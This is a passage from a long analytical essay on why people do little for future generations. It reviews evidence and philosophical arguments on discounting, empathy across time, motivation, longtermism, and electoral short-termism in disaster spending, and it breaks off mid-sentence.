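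Respondents can move a rating from 30 to 80 without lowering anyone else's protection. People who want more protection for the year 2300 on such a scale may also have given over half of their 100 points to the present. The surveys by Martínez and Winter show that concern for future people is widespread and not partisan, but they don't measure how people weigh it against other things they want.

### Time or social distance?

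All these results show people giving less weight to later generations in some settings. Economists often interpret this as pure time preference, assuming that people discount a life in 2090 for the same reason they discount a payment due next year. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes the two kinds of discounting. The philosopher Preston Greene goes further in *Social bias, not time bias* (2024), arguing that people favour the present generation because they feel close to its members, and that when those members live has little to do with it.

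Part of the argument is that people want pleasures soon because waiting is unpleasant. A child goes to bed early on Christmas Eve so that she can sleep through the wait. Nobody alive now will experience the wait for 2300, so this kind of impatience shouldn't apply to it. Greene also cites experiments in which the preference for having pleasures sooner shrinks or disappears when the pleasures are someone else's. Similarly, Kölle and Wenner found that people showed almost no present bias when dividing up another person's work.

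Another part of the argument is a thought experiment in which Cleopatra could have an extra dessert at the cost of a stranger's death many centuries later. She probably would not care whether the stranger died in 1522 or 2022, since both would be equally remote from her, but she might care whether the victim was a queen or a commoner. Greene wants economists to measure social closeness directly. In the usual method, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, then choose between, say, $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given place on the list.

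Greene's account explains some of the survey results better than pure time preference does. If people respond to closeness, discounting should be steep at first and then flatten, because a neighbour and a stranger differ more in closeness than two strangers do. Cropper and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The account also fits the finding that people were more generous in Britain, where the question put the beneficiaries in "your children's" generation.

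Social distance would not explain the five-year results. Almost everyone whom pollution will kill in five years is alive today, and they are anonymous Americans, no more socially distant than this year's victims. Yet the median respondent valued saving one life now as much as saving 2.3 lives in five years. Doubt about the programme, hope for a technical solution or a wish to deal with today's problem first would explain this. Participants in the questionnaire studies also cared less about people a million years away than about people 100,000 years away, though neither group contains anyone's recognisable relatives. Some participants may have doubted that there would be any humans in a million years.

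Greene could reply that a later date makes people seem more remote, and cites research suggesting that time affects such choices only through perceived closeness. This reply would defend the theory but make it hard to test. If being born later is a form of social distance, researchers can't separate the two explanations with a survey that changes only the date. They would have to vary closeness while keeping the date fixed, for instance by comparing a respondent's own descendants in 2300 with strangers in the same year.

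Work on groups suggests that social and temporal distance do interact. "Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism", another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, by Schubert, Caviola and two co-authors, examines the tendency to put members of one's own group first. For example, an American who would much rather help another American than a Kenyan today has a weaker preference between the two if both live far in the future. One possible reason is that people favour their own group partly because its members can return favours or damage their reputation, and nobody in 2300 can do either. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* cites work by Schubert and colleagues for the related point that social and temporal distance don't necessarily compound. People may not discount a foreigner in 2300 once for being foreign and again for living in the future.

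Greene is probably right that impatience has little to do with how people rank generations. The evidence that social closeness explains the whole ranking is much weaker, because doubt about the future could produce many of the same answers. Whether this ranking is justified is a separate question.

### What stated concern establishes

Lower regard for the next two generations is a poor explanation of why people sacrifice so little for them. When Britons chose between policies of equal cost, only a minority put their own generation first. Lower regard better explains why people sacrifice so little for the distant future. Most participants placed about the next seven generations clearly inside their circle of concern, but someone born around 2300 belongs to roughly the eleventh. Part of the reason most Americans decline to pay for a lower sea level in 2300 may be that they don't care very much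 about the people who will live beside it.

Respondents gave up nothing by giving these answers, since a government would have paid for the pollution programmes and flood defences, and the ratings involved no spending. To test whether stated concern predicts effort, the psychologists who developed the questionnaire gave 1,197 people a tedious task. Participants searched pages of two-digit numbers for numbers with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Each page they completed earned 10 to 30 cents for a charity that works to protect the long-term future, and they could stop after any page.

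People with impartial concern completed 3.25 pages on average, and the others completed 2.08, a difference of d = 0.33. Stated concern therefore predicted behaviour, but it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how much work people did. The most concerned fifth of participants, who had rated the welfare of people a million years away at 75 or more out of 100, stopped after about three pages of a possible twelve.

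## Why does accepting a duty to the future seldom lead to action?

Accepting a duty usually gives people some motivation to carry it out, but seldom enough to outweigh what they would have to give up. Birnbacher's main explanation is that other motives, such as affection and the fear of a row, add enough motivation for people to act on duties to their neighbours, but are missing for duties to people in 2300. Some parts of this explanation have much better evidence than others.

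### Does judging an act right move anyone to do it?

Internalists about moral motivation hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has at least some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that a person could sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and *Motivação moral* (2022), a Portuguese article on the debate, treats the possibility of amoralists as the point on which the two sides disagree.

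Everyday experience seems to favour internalism. In *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues use the example of someone who says that eating meat is wrong. If she shows no reluctance to eat it, we doubt that she meant what she said. Michael Smith adds that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. Externalists reply that good people are also motivated by a general wish to do the right thing, whatever that is. Smith finds this motive oddly abstract for a good person. But an abstract wish to do right may be most of the motivation available for helping people in 2300, whom nobody knows.

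Birnbacher takes a middle position, closer to internalism. Accepting a moral rule is more than believing a fact, he argues, because the rule also enters a person's motives. But competing motives are nearly always present, and acceptance alone rarely beats them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the common ground in similar terms: moral judgements typically motivate us "at least to some degree". (Birnbacher names Bernard Williams as an internalist. Williams's best-known thesis was about when a person has a reason to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* treats as a different issue.)

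To illustrate the middle position with invented numbers, suppose Ruth's sense of duty is strong enough to make her accept 20 units of expense and bother. Her old ash tree is leaning over the neighbour's roof, and having it felled would take 50 units, so duty alone won't make her call the tree surgeon. But she also likes her neighbour, which adds 15, and dreads his complaints, which adds 30, so she calls. Installing the heat pump would also take more than 20 units, but people living in 2300 give her no such extra motives, so she doesn't install it.

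The evidence fits the claim that acceptance brings a little motivation. In the number-searching task, people with impartial concern for future generations completed about one more page than the others. Birnbacher cites a 2003 study by Russell and colleagues in which most people judged it unjust to impose climate change on future generations, and those who felt the injustice more strongly said they were more willing to act. Neither result refutes externalism, since caring about others may make people more likely both to agree with such statements and to make an effort.

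### Victims without faces

Birnbacher argues that a duty to the future lacks the strong feelings that help move us to act for people in danger now. He draws on Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, who wrote in 1978 about "identified" and "statistical" victims. Trapped miners or people under earthquake rubble arouse such feelings, and we spend money rescuing them even when spending it on prevention would do more good. Everyone who will live in 2300 is a statistical victim. Television crews face the same difficulty, because they can film a flood but not a desert that has not yet spread.

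In a 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic invited people to give some of their $5 payment to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about hunger. But Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis put the average correlation for this "identified victim effect" at only about 0.05, and a large replication of the Rokia experiment published in 2023 found no effect. Andina and Sacco (2023), in *Emotions for Future People*, argue that the identified victim effect, together with weaker empathy for people unlike ourselves, is the main reason we struggle to care about future generations. The effect found in the meta-analysis is probably too small to explain that much.

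Distance in time weakens sympathy even when the victim has a name. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, the psychologists Matthew Coleman and David DeSteno asked 399 people to imagine Mary, who trips while jogging and breaks her ankle. Half read that this happened in 2022 and half that it happened in 2047. Those who read about 2047 felt less distressed (d = 0.23). In a second study, 672 people imagined Mary struggling to breathe, and the difference was d = 0.28.

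In a third study, 2,448 participants each decided how much of $20 to give to the Clean Air Task Force, a real charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the decisions of five people chosen at random. Participants who read about people suffering from respiratory illness today gave $10.50 on average, while those who read about people suffering from it 200 years from now gave $9.89, about 6% less. Coleman and DeSteno point out that a small difference adds up over millions of donors, but this one is far too small to explain how little people do for the distant future. The design may understate the difference, because each participant saw only one date, while real donors can compare a charity for the distant future with one for people alive now.

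In the last study, some participants spent 30 seconds imagining Mary 200 years from now in as much detail as possible, including the expression on her face and the sounds she made. Their empathy for her rose to the level that other participants felt for a Mary living today. But nobody did the same exercise for the present-day Mary, so the study shows that vivid imagining increases empathy, not that it removes the effect of time. The study also measured empathy but not giving.

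### Hume and Kant on distant people

David Hume and Immanuel Kant seem to disagree about whether anyone can care for humanity at large. Hume denied that people feel any "love of mankind, merely as such". He thought another person's misery affects us when it is close to us and vividly presented. Because an animal's misery can affect us in the same way, he concluded that the feeling is sympathy and not a love of our species. Kant, in an essay on the philosophy of history, claimed that human nature "cannot be indifferent" to what happens to our species even in the most distant epoch, provided we can expect it with certainty.

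Hume denied a general love and Kant denied complete indifference, so both could be right. Coleman and DeSteno's participants rated their empathy for someone suffering in 200 years at 5.33 on a scale from 1 to 9, against 6.03 for someone suffering today, so their empathy was weaker but they were not indifferent. The 30-second exercise had the effect Hume would have expected. Kant's proviso about certainty matters a good deal, because people are seldom certain about the harms of 2300.

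Birnbacher agrees with Hume about what motivates people in practice. He writes that people readily profess a love of humanity but seldom live by it, and that they usually put loyalty to family, group or country first when the two conflict. Even those who preached universal brotherhood, he notes, usually excluded some people, such as tyrants, heathens or capitalists.

### Nobody to thank us or complain

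Neighbours can return our favours or protest when we wrong them, and our children and grandchildren can object to the debts we leave them, but people born in 2270 can do none of this while we are alive. They can at most honour their benefactors with statues, street names and reprinted books, and Birnbacher doubts that this prospect motivates many people outside a small elite.

Researchers have little direct evidence on whether people fail to act on this duty because future people cannot reciprocate, since no experiment can give the people of 2300 the power to reward or punish anyone. The closest evidence is that people favour their own group less strongly when everyone concerned lives far in the future, but the loss of reciprocity is only one possible reason for that.

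*Why we need future generations* argues that reciprocity with future people does exist. On one version of the argument, future generations already benefit us because the prospect of their existence gives meaning and value to much of what we do, such as research that takes several lifetimes. The paper rejects that version in favour of an economic one. Either version, if right, would give people alive now a reason to make sure that someone will be living in 2300, but little reason to care whether the sea is half a metre higher by then. The benefit comes from expecting successors, and successors living with higher seas would still provide it. People in 2300 also cannot withdraw the benefit if we treat them badly.

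### Doubting that it will work

Psychologists call the belief that one's action will achieve its goal a control belief. Birnbacher argues that motivation is unstable without it, citing 1982 research on air pollution. Coleman and DeSteno cite Lim and DeSteno (2020), who found that people's compassion depends on believing they can do something about the suffering.

Someone deciding whether to act for people living in 2300 has several reasons to doubt that it will help. The forecast may be wrong. Engineers may find an easier solution, as many respondents in the American pollution surveys expected. Other people alive today may not do their share, in which case Ruth's heat pump will make no noticeable difference. Even if they do, a later generation may undo the work. People who send money to earthquake victims face the first three doubts to some degree, but rarely the last.

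A German survey shows that people assign responsibility to those they see as having control. *Wahrnehmung und Bewertung von Risiken* (Zwick and Renn, 2002) reports interviews with 1,508 residents of Baden-Württemberg in early 2001. Respondents could name up to two parties as chiefly responsible for controlling various risks. For crime, 71% named "everyone themselves", compared with 28% for climate change, for which 52% named industry and 50% the state. People can lock their doors against burglars, but no individual can lower the temperature. Respondents also had little faith in those they held responsible, since only about 15% thought that politicians protected citizens from the risks of climate change.

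### Duty when it is cheap

Birnbacher also relies on the low-cost hypothesis, which holds that people follow their environmental principles more readily the less money, time or pleasure they have to give up. On this view, Ruth's principles will affect how she sorts her rubbish but not how she heats her house. Birnbacher doubts that any government could impose a fuel tax high enough to stop traffic from growing, except in an acute crisis.

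His main example is the Baden-Württemberg survey, in which only 11% of people linked responsibility for climate change with their own way of living. Zwick and Renn's figures suggest why so much alarm led to so little action:

| View of climate change in 2001 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It poses great dangers to society | 54% |
| Its consequences could be catastrophic | 49% |
| "Everyone themselves" is among those chiefly responsible for controlling it | 28% |
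| The risk is unacceptable | about 25% |
| I feel personally threatened by it | 21% |

The 28% is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 11%. People may think that everyone should help even if they don't think their own driving is to blame. The survey also asked about the benefits of car traffic, which many people were weighing against the climate. On a scale from 0 to 6, respondents rated the benefit of cars to themselves at 3.8, well above the threat to themselves from climate change, at 2.7. For society as a whole, they rated the benefit and the threat almost equally, at 4.4 and 4.3.

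Later German figures show the same pattern. Ruddat (2023), in *Der Klimawandel*, reports that 79% of Germans say they try to help protect the climate through how they live, shop and travel, but that they would pay only about €5 a month on average for climate protection. Some 74% have bought efficient appliances and 53% buy green electricity, both of which require little of a household after the initial choice. No other type of action in the survey reached 50%. In a separate, unrepresentative poll of 1,767 people at the University of Stuttgart, 74% said they put on a jumper before turning up the heating, but only 21% had insulated their homes. Another 42% said they would like to. Cost can't be the whole reason for this gap, since many students rent and can't insulate a landlord's walls.

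The low-cost hypothesis doesn't explain every failure to act. In the AP-NORC poll, support for a carbon fee fell as the monthly cost rose, which the hypothesis predicts. But 62% did not support the fee even at $1 a month.

Bogun (2006) describes a common charge in Germany that the people who seem most environmentally aware are hypocrites who don't practise what they preach. Entzian offers a more charitable reading in *Denn sie tun nicht, was sie wissen*, based on interviews in which people told their life stories without knowing that the environment was the topic. The interviewees had found ways to reconcile their behaviour with their belief that they thought ecologically. If Entzian is right, many of them lack the motivation to change because they don't notice a gap between their beliefs and their actions.

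### Norman Care's case for pessimism

*The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* (2019) describes the argument of Norman Care's 1982 paper, which considers three motives that might lead people to make serious sacrifices for future generations.

Love or concern needs a particular person as its object. We don't know who future people will be or what they will want or fear, so we have no particular person to love. Care concluded that if people claim to love future generations, something other than those generations must have caused the feeling.

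Community bonding is the loyalty and trust that members of a joint enterprise feel, and it makes them feel guilty when they let the others down. Care thought this bonding requires members to exchange ideas about their common purpose, which we can't do with people who don't yet exist.

The remaining motive is a sense of shared fate with all human beings, wherever and whenever they live. It doesn't depend on knowing people or exchanging anything with them, so it could in principle extend to people living in 2300. Care accepted that people could have such a motive but doubted that many did, or that they could rely on it. He thought our institutions and the moral ideas we grow up with work against it, and that developing it would take an overhaul of society. He was therefore pessimistic that people would make serious sacrifices for future generations.

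Much of this argument depends on how Care defines his terms. If love must by definition be for a particular person, nobody can love the people of 2300, but some might still make sacrifices for them. The argument really rests on Care's judgement that the sense of shared fate is rare and weak, which is a claim about how people behave.

*The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* gives the best reply to Care, which is that we also fail to act on our duty to living strangers on other continents, with whom we exchange nothing. The problem may therefore have less to do with the future than Care supposed, though this doesn't make anyone more generous to future people. The donation experiment strengthens the reply, because people gave nearly as much to strangers 200 years away as to strangers alive today. If whatever moves people to help unknown contemporaries also extends to the distant future,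 Care was wrong to treat that motivation as barely available. But the participants were dividing $20 that they had only a tiny chance of receiving, and Care was writing about serious sacrifice.

The paper also gives two examples of serious sacrifice, which the philosopher Ernest Partridge took from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. During the famine of 1921, starving villagers on the Volga refused to eat the seed grain stacked in the next field, saying, "We do not steal from the future." During the siege of Leningrad, large stores of edible seeds in a research institute went untouched while nearly a million people starved. These cases show that people can give up a great deal for those who come later. The villagers, though, were protecting a harvest that they or their neighbours might live to eat, not people in 2300. Birnbacher also thinks pure pessimism is unrealistic, mainly because it leaves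 out indirect motives such as love of one's children.

### Is discounting a failure of motivation?

Birnbacher thinks that people who discount the future lack the motivation to prevent a distant loss, rather than misjudging its size. He compares them to a mountaineer who knows exactly how high he has to climb to reach a shelter but doesn't feel like climbing. Economists have often implied that people do misjudge the loss, by calling neglect of the future myopia or, in Arthur Pigou's phrase, a defective "telescopic faculty".

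Coleman and DeSteno's first two studies come close to a test, because they measured how much pain people expected Mary to suffer separately from how much it distressed them. Participants expected her to be in roughly the same pain whether she lived now or in 25 years, but the future Mary distressed them less. This supports Birnbacher, although people in both studies expected the future pain to be very slightly milder (d of about 0.15 each time). Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest a small real difference, about half the size of the difference in distress. A replication that measured only expected pain found no difference.

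Coleman and DeSteno infer that logical arguments against discounting may persuade few people, since people already accept that future pain hurts as much as present pain. But someone can expect Mary's pain to be the same in 2047 and still think it matters less. When the second study asked whether we should value future lives equally with present ones, the average answer was near the middle of a 7-point scale, at 3.81 among those who had read about Mary in the present and 4.33 among those who had read about her in the future. Many participants therefore did not accept the principle that Birnbacher assumes most people accept.

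The same participants chose between treating 3 people now and 300 people in 50 years, and on average they leaned towards the 3. Someone indifferent between the two would give a life in 50 years 1/100 of the weight of a life now, which implies an annual discount factor δ of about 0.912, a loss of nearly 9% a year. That figure reflects both belief and motivation, while Birnbacher's account covers only the participants who agree that future lives count equally. His account also does not cover people who doubt that a treatment promised in 50 years will ever reach a patient, since they are neither misjudging the loss nor lacking motivation.

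## Is caring less about distant people a mistake?

Whether caring less about distant people is a mistake depends on the reason. Hardly any philosophers now defend caring less about people in 2300 purely because of the date, and a good argument could in principle correct anyone who does. Other reasons for caring less are sound, and people who rely on them are not making a mistake.

### The case that it is an error

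Arthur Pigou wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that our "telescopic faculty" is defective. He thought people see future pleasures as smaller than they are, and so save too little and use up natural resources too fast. He wanted governments to act as trustees for the unborn.

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on "the weakness of the imagination". Under the rule he derived, a nation would save far more than almost anyone would recommend. Yet in 1925 he had told a Cambridge discussion society that the eventual death of everything on a cooling Earth didn't trouble him, because "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". The remark was partly a joke, but it suggests that someone can easily reject discounting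 in theory and still be comfortable with it in practice.

Pigou and Ramsey treated neglect of the future as a fault, but they had little to say to someone who sees the future clearly and still prefers the present. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against that preference in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). A social discount rate is the percentage by which a government reduces the weight of costs and benefits for each year of delay. At a rate of 5%, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths 500 years from now. Parfit had already asked, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, why deaths from escaped radiation should matter less because they happen later. The story of Cleopatra's dessert, which Greene adapted, also comes from Cowen and Parfit. They ask how anyone could justify to a 21-year-old dying of cancer that the cause was Cleopatra's wish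 for a second helping.

Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, adds a test of whether time matters in itself. Suppose the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on without anyone noticing. You would have just as much reason to buy a present today for your partner's birthday tomorrow, even though the birthday would be a thousand years away.

Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports that moral philosophers largely agree on rejecting pure time preference altogether. People who defend discounting therefore usually appeal to something that tends to come with time, such as uncertainty. Cowen and Parfit nearly always reply that we should discount for that thing directly rather than for time.

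### Uncertainty

One reason to give distant effects less weight is that forecasts about 2300 are more likely to be wrong than forecasts about next year. Cowen and Parfit agree that unlikely effects deserve less weight. But likelihood doesn't fall by a fixed percentage every year, and some late effects are more likely than early ones. Suppose engineers bury radioactive waste in containers built to last 500 years. A leak in 2600 is much more likely than a leak in 2030, yet a 5% annual discount rate would make a death from the later leak count for less than a trillionth of a death today.

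The chance that humanity will have died out, leaving nobody to benefit, does grow steadily with time. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, allowed for this with a rate of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance that anyone will be alive in 2300 is 0.999^274, or about 76%, so a life then has about three-quarters of the weight of a life today. A life 100 years away has about 90%, so 1.1 of them would count as much as one life today, whereas the median American in the surveys by Cropper and colleagues required 45.

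Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also give extinction risk as one reason for a small discount rate. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends this kind of discounting against Parfit's objections and concludes that the justified rates tend to be lower than those economists infer from people's behaviour.

### Richer successors

If people in 2300 are much richer than we are, an extra dollar will do less for them. Economists express this in an equation named after Ramsey, which Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys along with the arguments about pure time preference:

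discount rate on money = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is the rate for time itself, g is the yearly growth in what people consume, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar. The Stern Review set η at 1, g at 1.3% and ρ at 0.1% (the allowance for extinction), which gives a discount rate of 1.4% a year. At that rate, a dollar of flood damage in 2300 counts for about 2 cents today. Almost all of the reduction comes from the assumption that people will be about 34 times richer by then.

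Cowen and Parfit accept that extra money matters less to the rich. If future people are richer than us, this is a reason to give less weight to a dollar they lose, but not to a death by drowning. If consumption instead shrank by 0.2% a year, future people would be poorer, and a dollar of damage in 2300 would count for about $1.73 today, before any allowance for extinction.

They make a similar point about investment. Money set aside now will grow, so compensating a future victim may cost us little today. But the injury would be just as serious, and we might never set the money aside.

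### Special relations

Most people think they may give the most weight to their own children, a little less to their grandchildren, and so on down the generations. Cowen and Parfit allow that this might justify a discount for kinship, but the discount has to stop somewhere, because we owe something even to strangers, and our remote descendants can't matter less than strangers do. It also doesn't apply to grave harms. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but if it knows that the fallout from a nuclear test will kill several people, it can't make the deaths matter less by moving the test to another part of the world. Ruth may pay for her daughter's piano lessons and not for a stranger's, but she may not save money for the lessons by dumping rubble in the stranger's garden.

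Mogensen thinks philosophers have neglected this defence of discounting. In his version, as Riedener describes it, the present generation as a whole is less closely related to each successive generation, just as a woman is less closely related to her great-grandchildren than to her grandchildren. But Mogensen accepts that kinship never justifies caring less about future people than about unrelated people alive now. Participants in Coleman and DeSteno's donation experiment were already close to that limit, since they gave nearly as much to help people 200 years away as to help people today.

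Cowen and Parfit also consider the objection that without discounting we would have to give up almost everything for future generations, as Ramsey's rule seemed to require. They reply that, if so, we should say that nobody has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, without pretending that the people who would benefit are less important.

### Riedener's case for caring less

Riedener wants to show that people in the far future should matter less to us than living strangers do. He needs a new kind of reason, because kinship, gratitude and friendship are only reasons to favour some people over strangers.

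He makes two assumptions. The first is an objective list theory, on which a life goes well partly because it contains certain good things, such as friendship, achievement or virtue, whatever the person's attitude to them. The second is that lives in the far future will be radically unlike ours, in ways we can't now specify. For example, he imagines people who sense magnetic fields and go to concerts of "schmusic", in which magnets move around the audience.

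Riedener's argument from authenticity starts with Leah, who teaches Zen although she secretly finds meditation tedious and doesn't understand the philosophy. Riedener thinks she has less reason to go on teaching because she doesn't appreciate the value she is acting on. Leah at least knows what Zen is, whereas someone who works for the welfare of people a million years away can't appreciate what those people will value, or even know what it is. They can only aim at welfare in the abstract. If inauthenticity weakens a reason to act, we have weaker reasons to help these people than to help our contemporaries, whose friendships and ambitions we understand.

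Riedener concedes that the argument fails if pleasure is all that matters, since we know what pleasure is. A better reply, which accepts both of his assumptions, is that we may have no idea what people in the far future will enjoy, but we can make a good guess at what would ruin their lives, such as hunger or losing their homes. Riedener considers a related idea, that we could care about broad categories such as art. He answers that if you found Schönberg's music unnerving, it would be inauthentic to promote it merely because it was art. That answer is fairly convincing about music but much less so about hunger, which we can understand without sharing anyone's tastes.

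Riedener's argument from meaning starts with Egan, a sperm donor, and Djamila, who raises the resulting child, Imani. Imani has a good life, and Egan claims that her life gives his as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Most people would disagree, even if data from the sperm bank had let him predict how well she would do. Riedener argues that doing good adds meaning to your life to the extent that the result expresses who you are. Imani's love of the accordion, for example, reflects years of Djamila's encouragement. The effects of anything we do for people a million years from now will depend on so many accidents that they will express almost nothing of who we are. He suggests that our enjoyment of classical music likewise added little meaning to the lives of the Neanderthals among our ancestors.

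A natural objection is that this is self-indulgent, since the quality of the helper's life should count for little against the needs of the person helped. Riedener replies that morality can't require people to ignore such concerns completely, and that the motive needn't be selfish. He imagines Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a gift for improving schools, who could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and funding better conditions on Chinese factory farms. She might stay in politics out of loyalty to her fellow Eritreans.

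But the difference might not be slight. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the huge value at stake in the far future creates a duty on any plausible moral theory, including theories that don't tell people to maximise the good. If 10^24 future people are at stake, counting each of them at a hundred-thousandth of a living person still leaves the equivalent of 10^19 people. Riedener answers that in some situations no number of far-future people should outweigh our contemporaries, but he admits that it's hard to say which situations, and this is the weakest point in his case. *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson 2023) presents a series of impossibility results showing that critics who reject longtermism on moral grounds, whatever the facts turn out to be, have to give up principles that most people would want to keep.

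Even if Riedener is right, his view gives us little excuse for neglecting the people of 2300. By "contemporaries" he means people living now or in roughly the next couple of hundred years, and by "far future people" those living ten thousand years or more from now. The people of 2300 are much closer to the first group. He also thinks we should probably do much more for the long-term future than we do.

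### Is there a duty to make the future go best?

In "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Charlotte Unruh questions whether we have to give future people the best possible world, even if they matter as much as anyone. She thinks those who assert a duty must show that it exists, and that causing harm is worse than failing to produce a benefit. On this view, it could be wrong for Ruth to help flood a town in 2300 by burning gas, but not wrong for her to refuse to pay for something that would make its residents happier. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, an essay on the collection, cites Unruh as a sceptic whose position still supports work to prevent catastrophes from new technologies.

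Another of Mogensen's arguments, from *Staking our future*, supports her conclusion. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, actions that greatly improve the distant future also change who will live in it. The people with wonderful lives would otherwise never have existed. Someone who never exists has no level of well-being, so these people are not better off than they would have been, and creating the better future benefits nobody in particular. It may be the best thing we could do without being required. Few people would say that a woman who can have a mildly happy child must have one. Floris (2026) describes the duty that most longtermists have in mind as undirected, meaning that we don't owe it to any particular person.

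But the same reasoning seems to excuse harm. Decades of high emissions affect where people live and whom they meet, so the people alive in 2300 would be different from those who would have lived under a cleaner policy. A family flooded out of its house that year could not say that the emissions made it worse off, because without them the family would not exist. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Those who think the family has still been wronged need an account of wrongdoing that doesn't require making anyone worse off, and such an account might bring back a duty to benefit future people too.

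Treating harm as worse than failing to help also raises a difficulty. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that ordinary actions have so many indirect consequences over the centuries, many of them harmful, that anyone who gave special weight to avoiding harm would have to do as little as possible. Unruh (2023) addresses this challenge in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*.

### Not caring and not knowing

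Someone can care about everyone equally and still do nothing for people living in 2300, because they don't know what would help. To an observer, this looks just like indifference. In "Coping with Myopia", the philosopher Philip Kitcher speculates about a world of "unusually thoughtful, other-directed, and public-spirited people". If such people still neglected the distant future, the most likely reason would be that they couldn't see far enough ahead, since they clearly care about others.

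In "Longtermist Myopia", Amanda Askell and Sven Neth argue that even people who believe that the distant future matters enormously may have good reasons to act much as short-sighted people do. The effects of an action may fade with time, which they call causal diffusion, or persist but become impossible to predict, which they call epistemic diffusion. Longtermists should also be unsure about ethics, so they should give some credence to the view that the right discount rate is above zero.

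*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* replies to the last of these by arguing that most people already discount the future, so a longtermist who wants humanity as a whole to discount less should act as if the rate were zero. For someone unsure of the right rate, the method of averaging also matters. Suppose she thinks zero and 3% are equally likely to be right. Averaging the weights that the two rates give to a life in 2300 yields about 0.5, while discounting at the average rate of 1.5% yields less than 0.02.

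The other two excuses, that effects fade and that we can't predict them, are unusually weak for sea level. The rise caused by today's emissions grows for centuries, and Nauels and colleagues can estimate a range for it. Someone who founds a school can say much less about its effects in 2300. Ignorance is a far stronger excuse over much longer periods. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can be justified in expecting any present action to do appreciable good more than a billion years from now. Christian Tarsney reaches a more mixed conclusion in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. He compares long-term and short-term projects on the assumption that predictable influence fades over time. Long-term projects can still have the higher expected value in his models, but on some assumptions only because of tiny chances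 of enormous benefits.

One way to tell ignorance from indifference is to remove the uncertainty and see whether people's choices change. The British survey by Graham and colleagues came close to this by telling people exactly how many lives each policy would save, and most respondents did not put their own generation first.

### Which reasons stand

The table sorts the reasons by how well they survive these arguments. The figures for 2300 use the Stern Review's assumptions.

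| Reason for giving less weight | Verdict | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit may never arrive, or nobody may be there to receive it | Survives | A discount that follows the odds; for extinction alone, a life in 2300 keeps about 76% of its weight |
| The recipients will be richer | Survives for money only | About 3 cents in the dollar for 2300; no discount on lives |
| The sacrifice would be too great | Survives as a limit on what we must give | No discount |
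| The benefit comes later | Fails | Nothing |
| Future people are hard to imagine | Fails | Nothing, though it may explain the neglect |
| They are less closely related to us | Disputed | At most, the weight we give to living strangers |
| Helping them is less authentic or meaningful | Disputed | Less concern for people many thousands of years away |
| We have no duty to give them the best future | Disputed | Declining to provide some benefits, but not causing harm |

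Moral argument can directly attack only the failed reasons, and doubt about whether a policy will work is not one of them. Many of the people who chose to save lives now in the American pollution surveys had doubts of this kind. Telling them that people in 2300 count equally would not answer their objection.

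## Do elections make governments short-sighted?

Elections give governments a reason to favour quick results. But politicians don't reliably become more short-sighted as an election approaches, and many voters say they want more spending on prevention than they get. Politicians' beliefs about voters seem to matter more than the date of the next election.

### Costs before the vote, benefits after it

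Suppose a mayor can spend $10 million on a flood barrier that will prevent an average of $1 million of damage a year for fifty years. Before discounting, the town would get back five times what it paid. But by the next election, three years away, residents will have paid the whole $10 million and avoided, on average, only $3 million of damage. If no flood has come, they will have seen no benefit at all. Many of the people who would benefit later will be too young to vote, or not yet born. A mayor who wants to be re-elected may therefore prefer to spend the money on something voters will notice sooner, such as resurfacing the roads.

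*The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviews 57 studies of when governments accept costs now for larger benefits later. The theory behind many of them goes back to 1975, when the economist William Nordhaus argued that governments cut unemployment before an election and deal with the resulting inflation afterwards. Other pressures also discourage governments from planning for the long term. A government can't be sure that its successor will finish what it starts, which makes long projects less worthwhile. Companies that know they would lose money from emissions cuts lobby against the cuts. Future people, as the philosopher Simon Caney says, "cannot vote or campaign or protest".

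### Relief wins votes

The best-known evidence that voters push governments toward short-sighted policy comes from US disaster spending. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

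They compared each county with its own record in other elections, so that its usual loyalties would not distort the result, and removed national swings. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

To find out what preparedness achieves, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with the preparedness money it had received over the previous two election cycles. Where that spending was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so 1% more preparedness prevented

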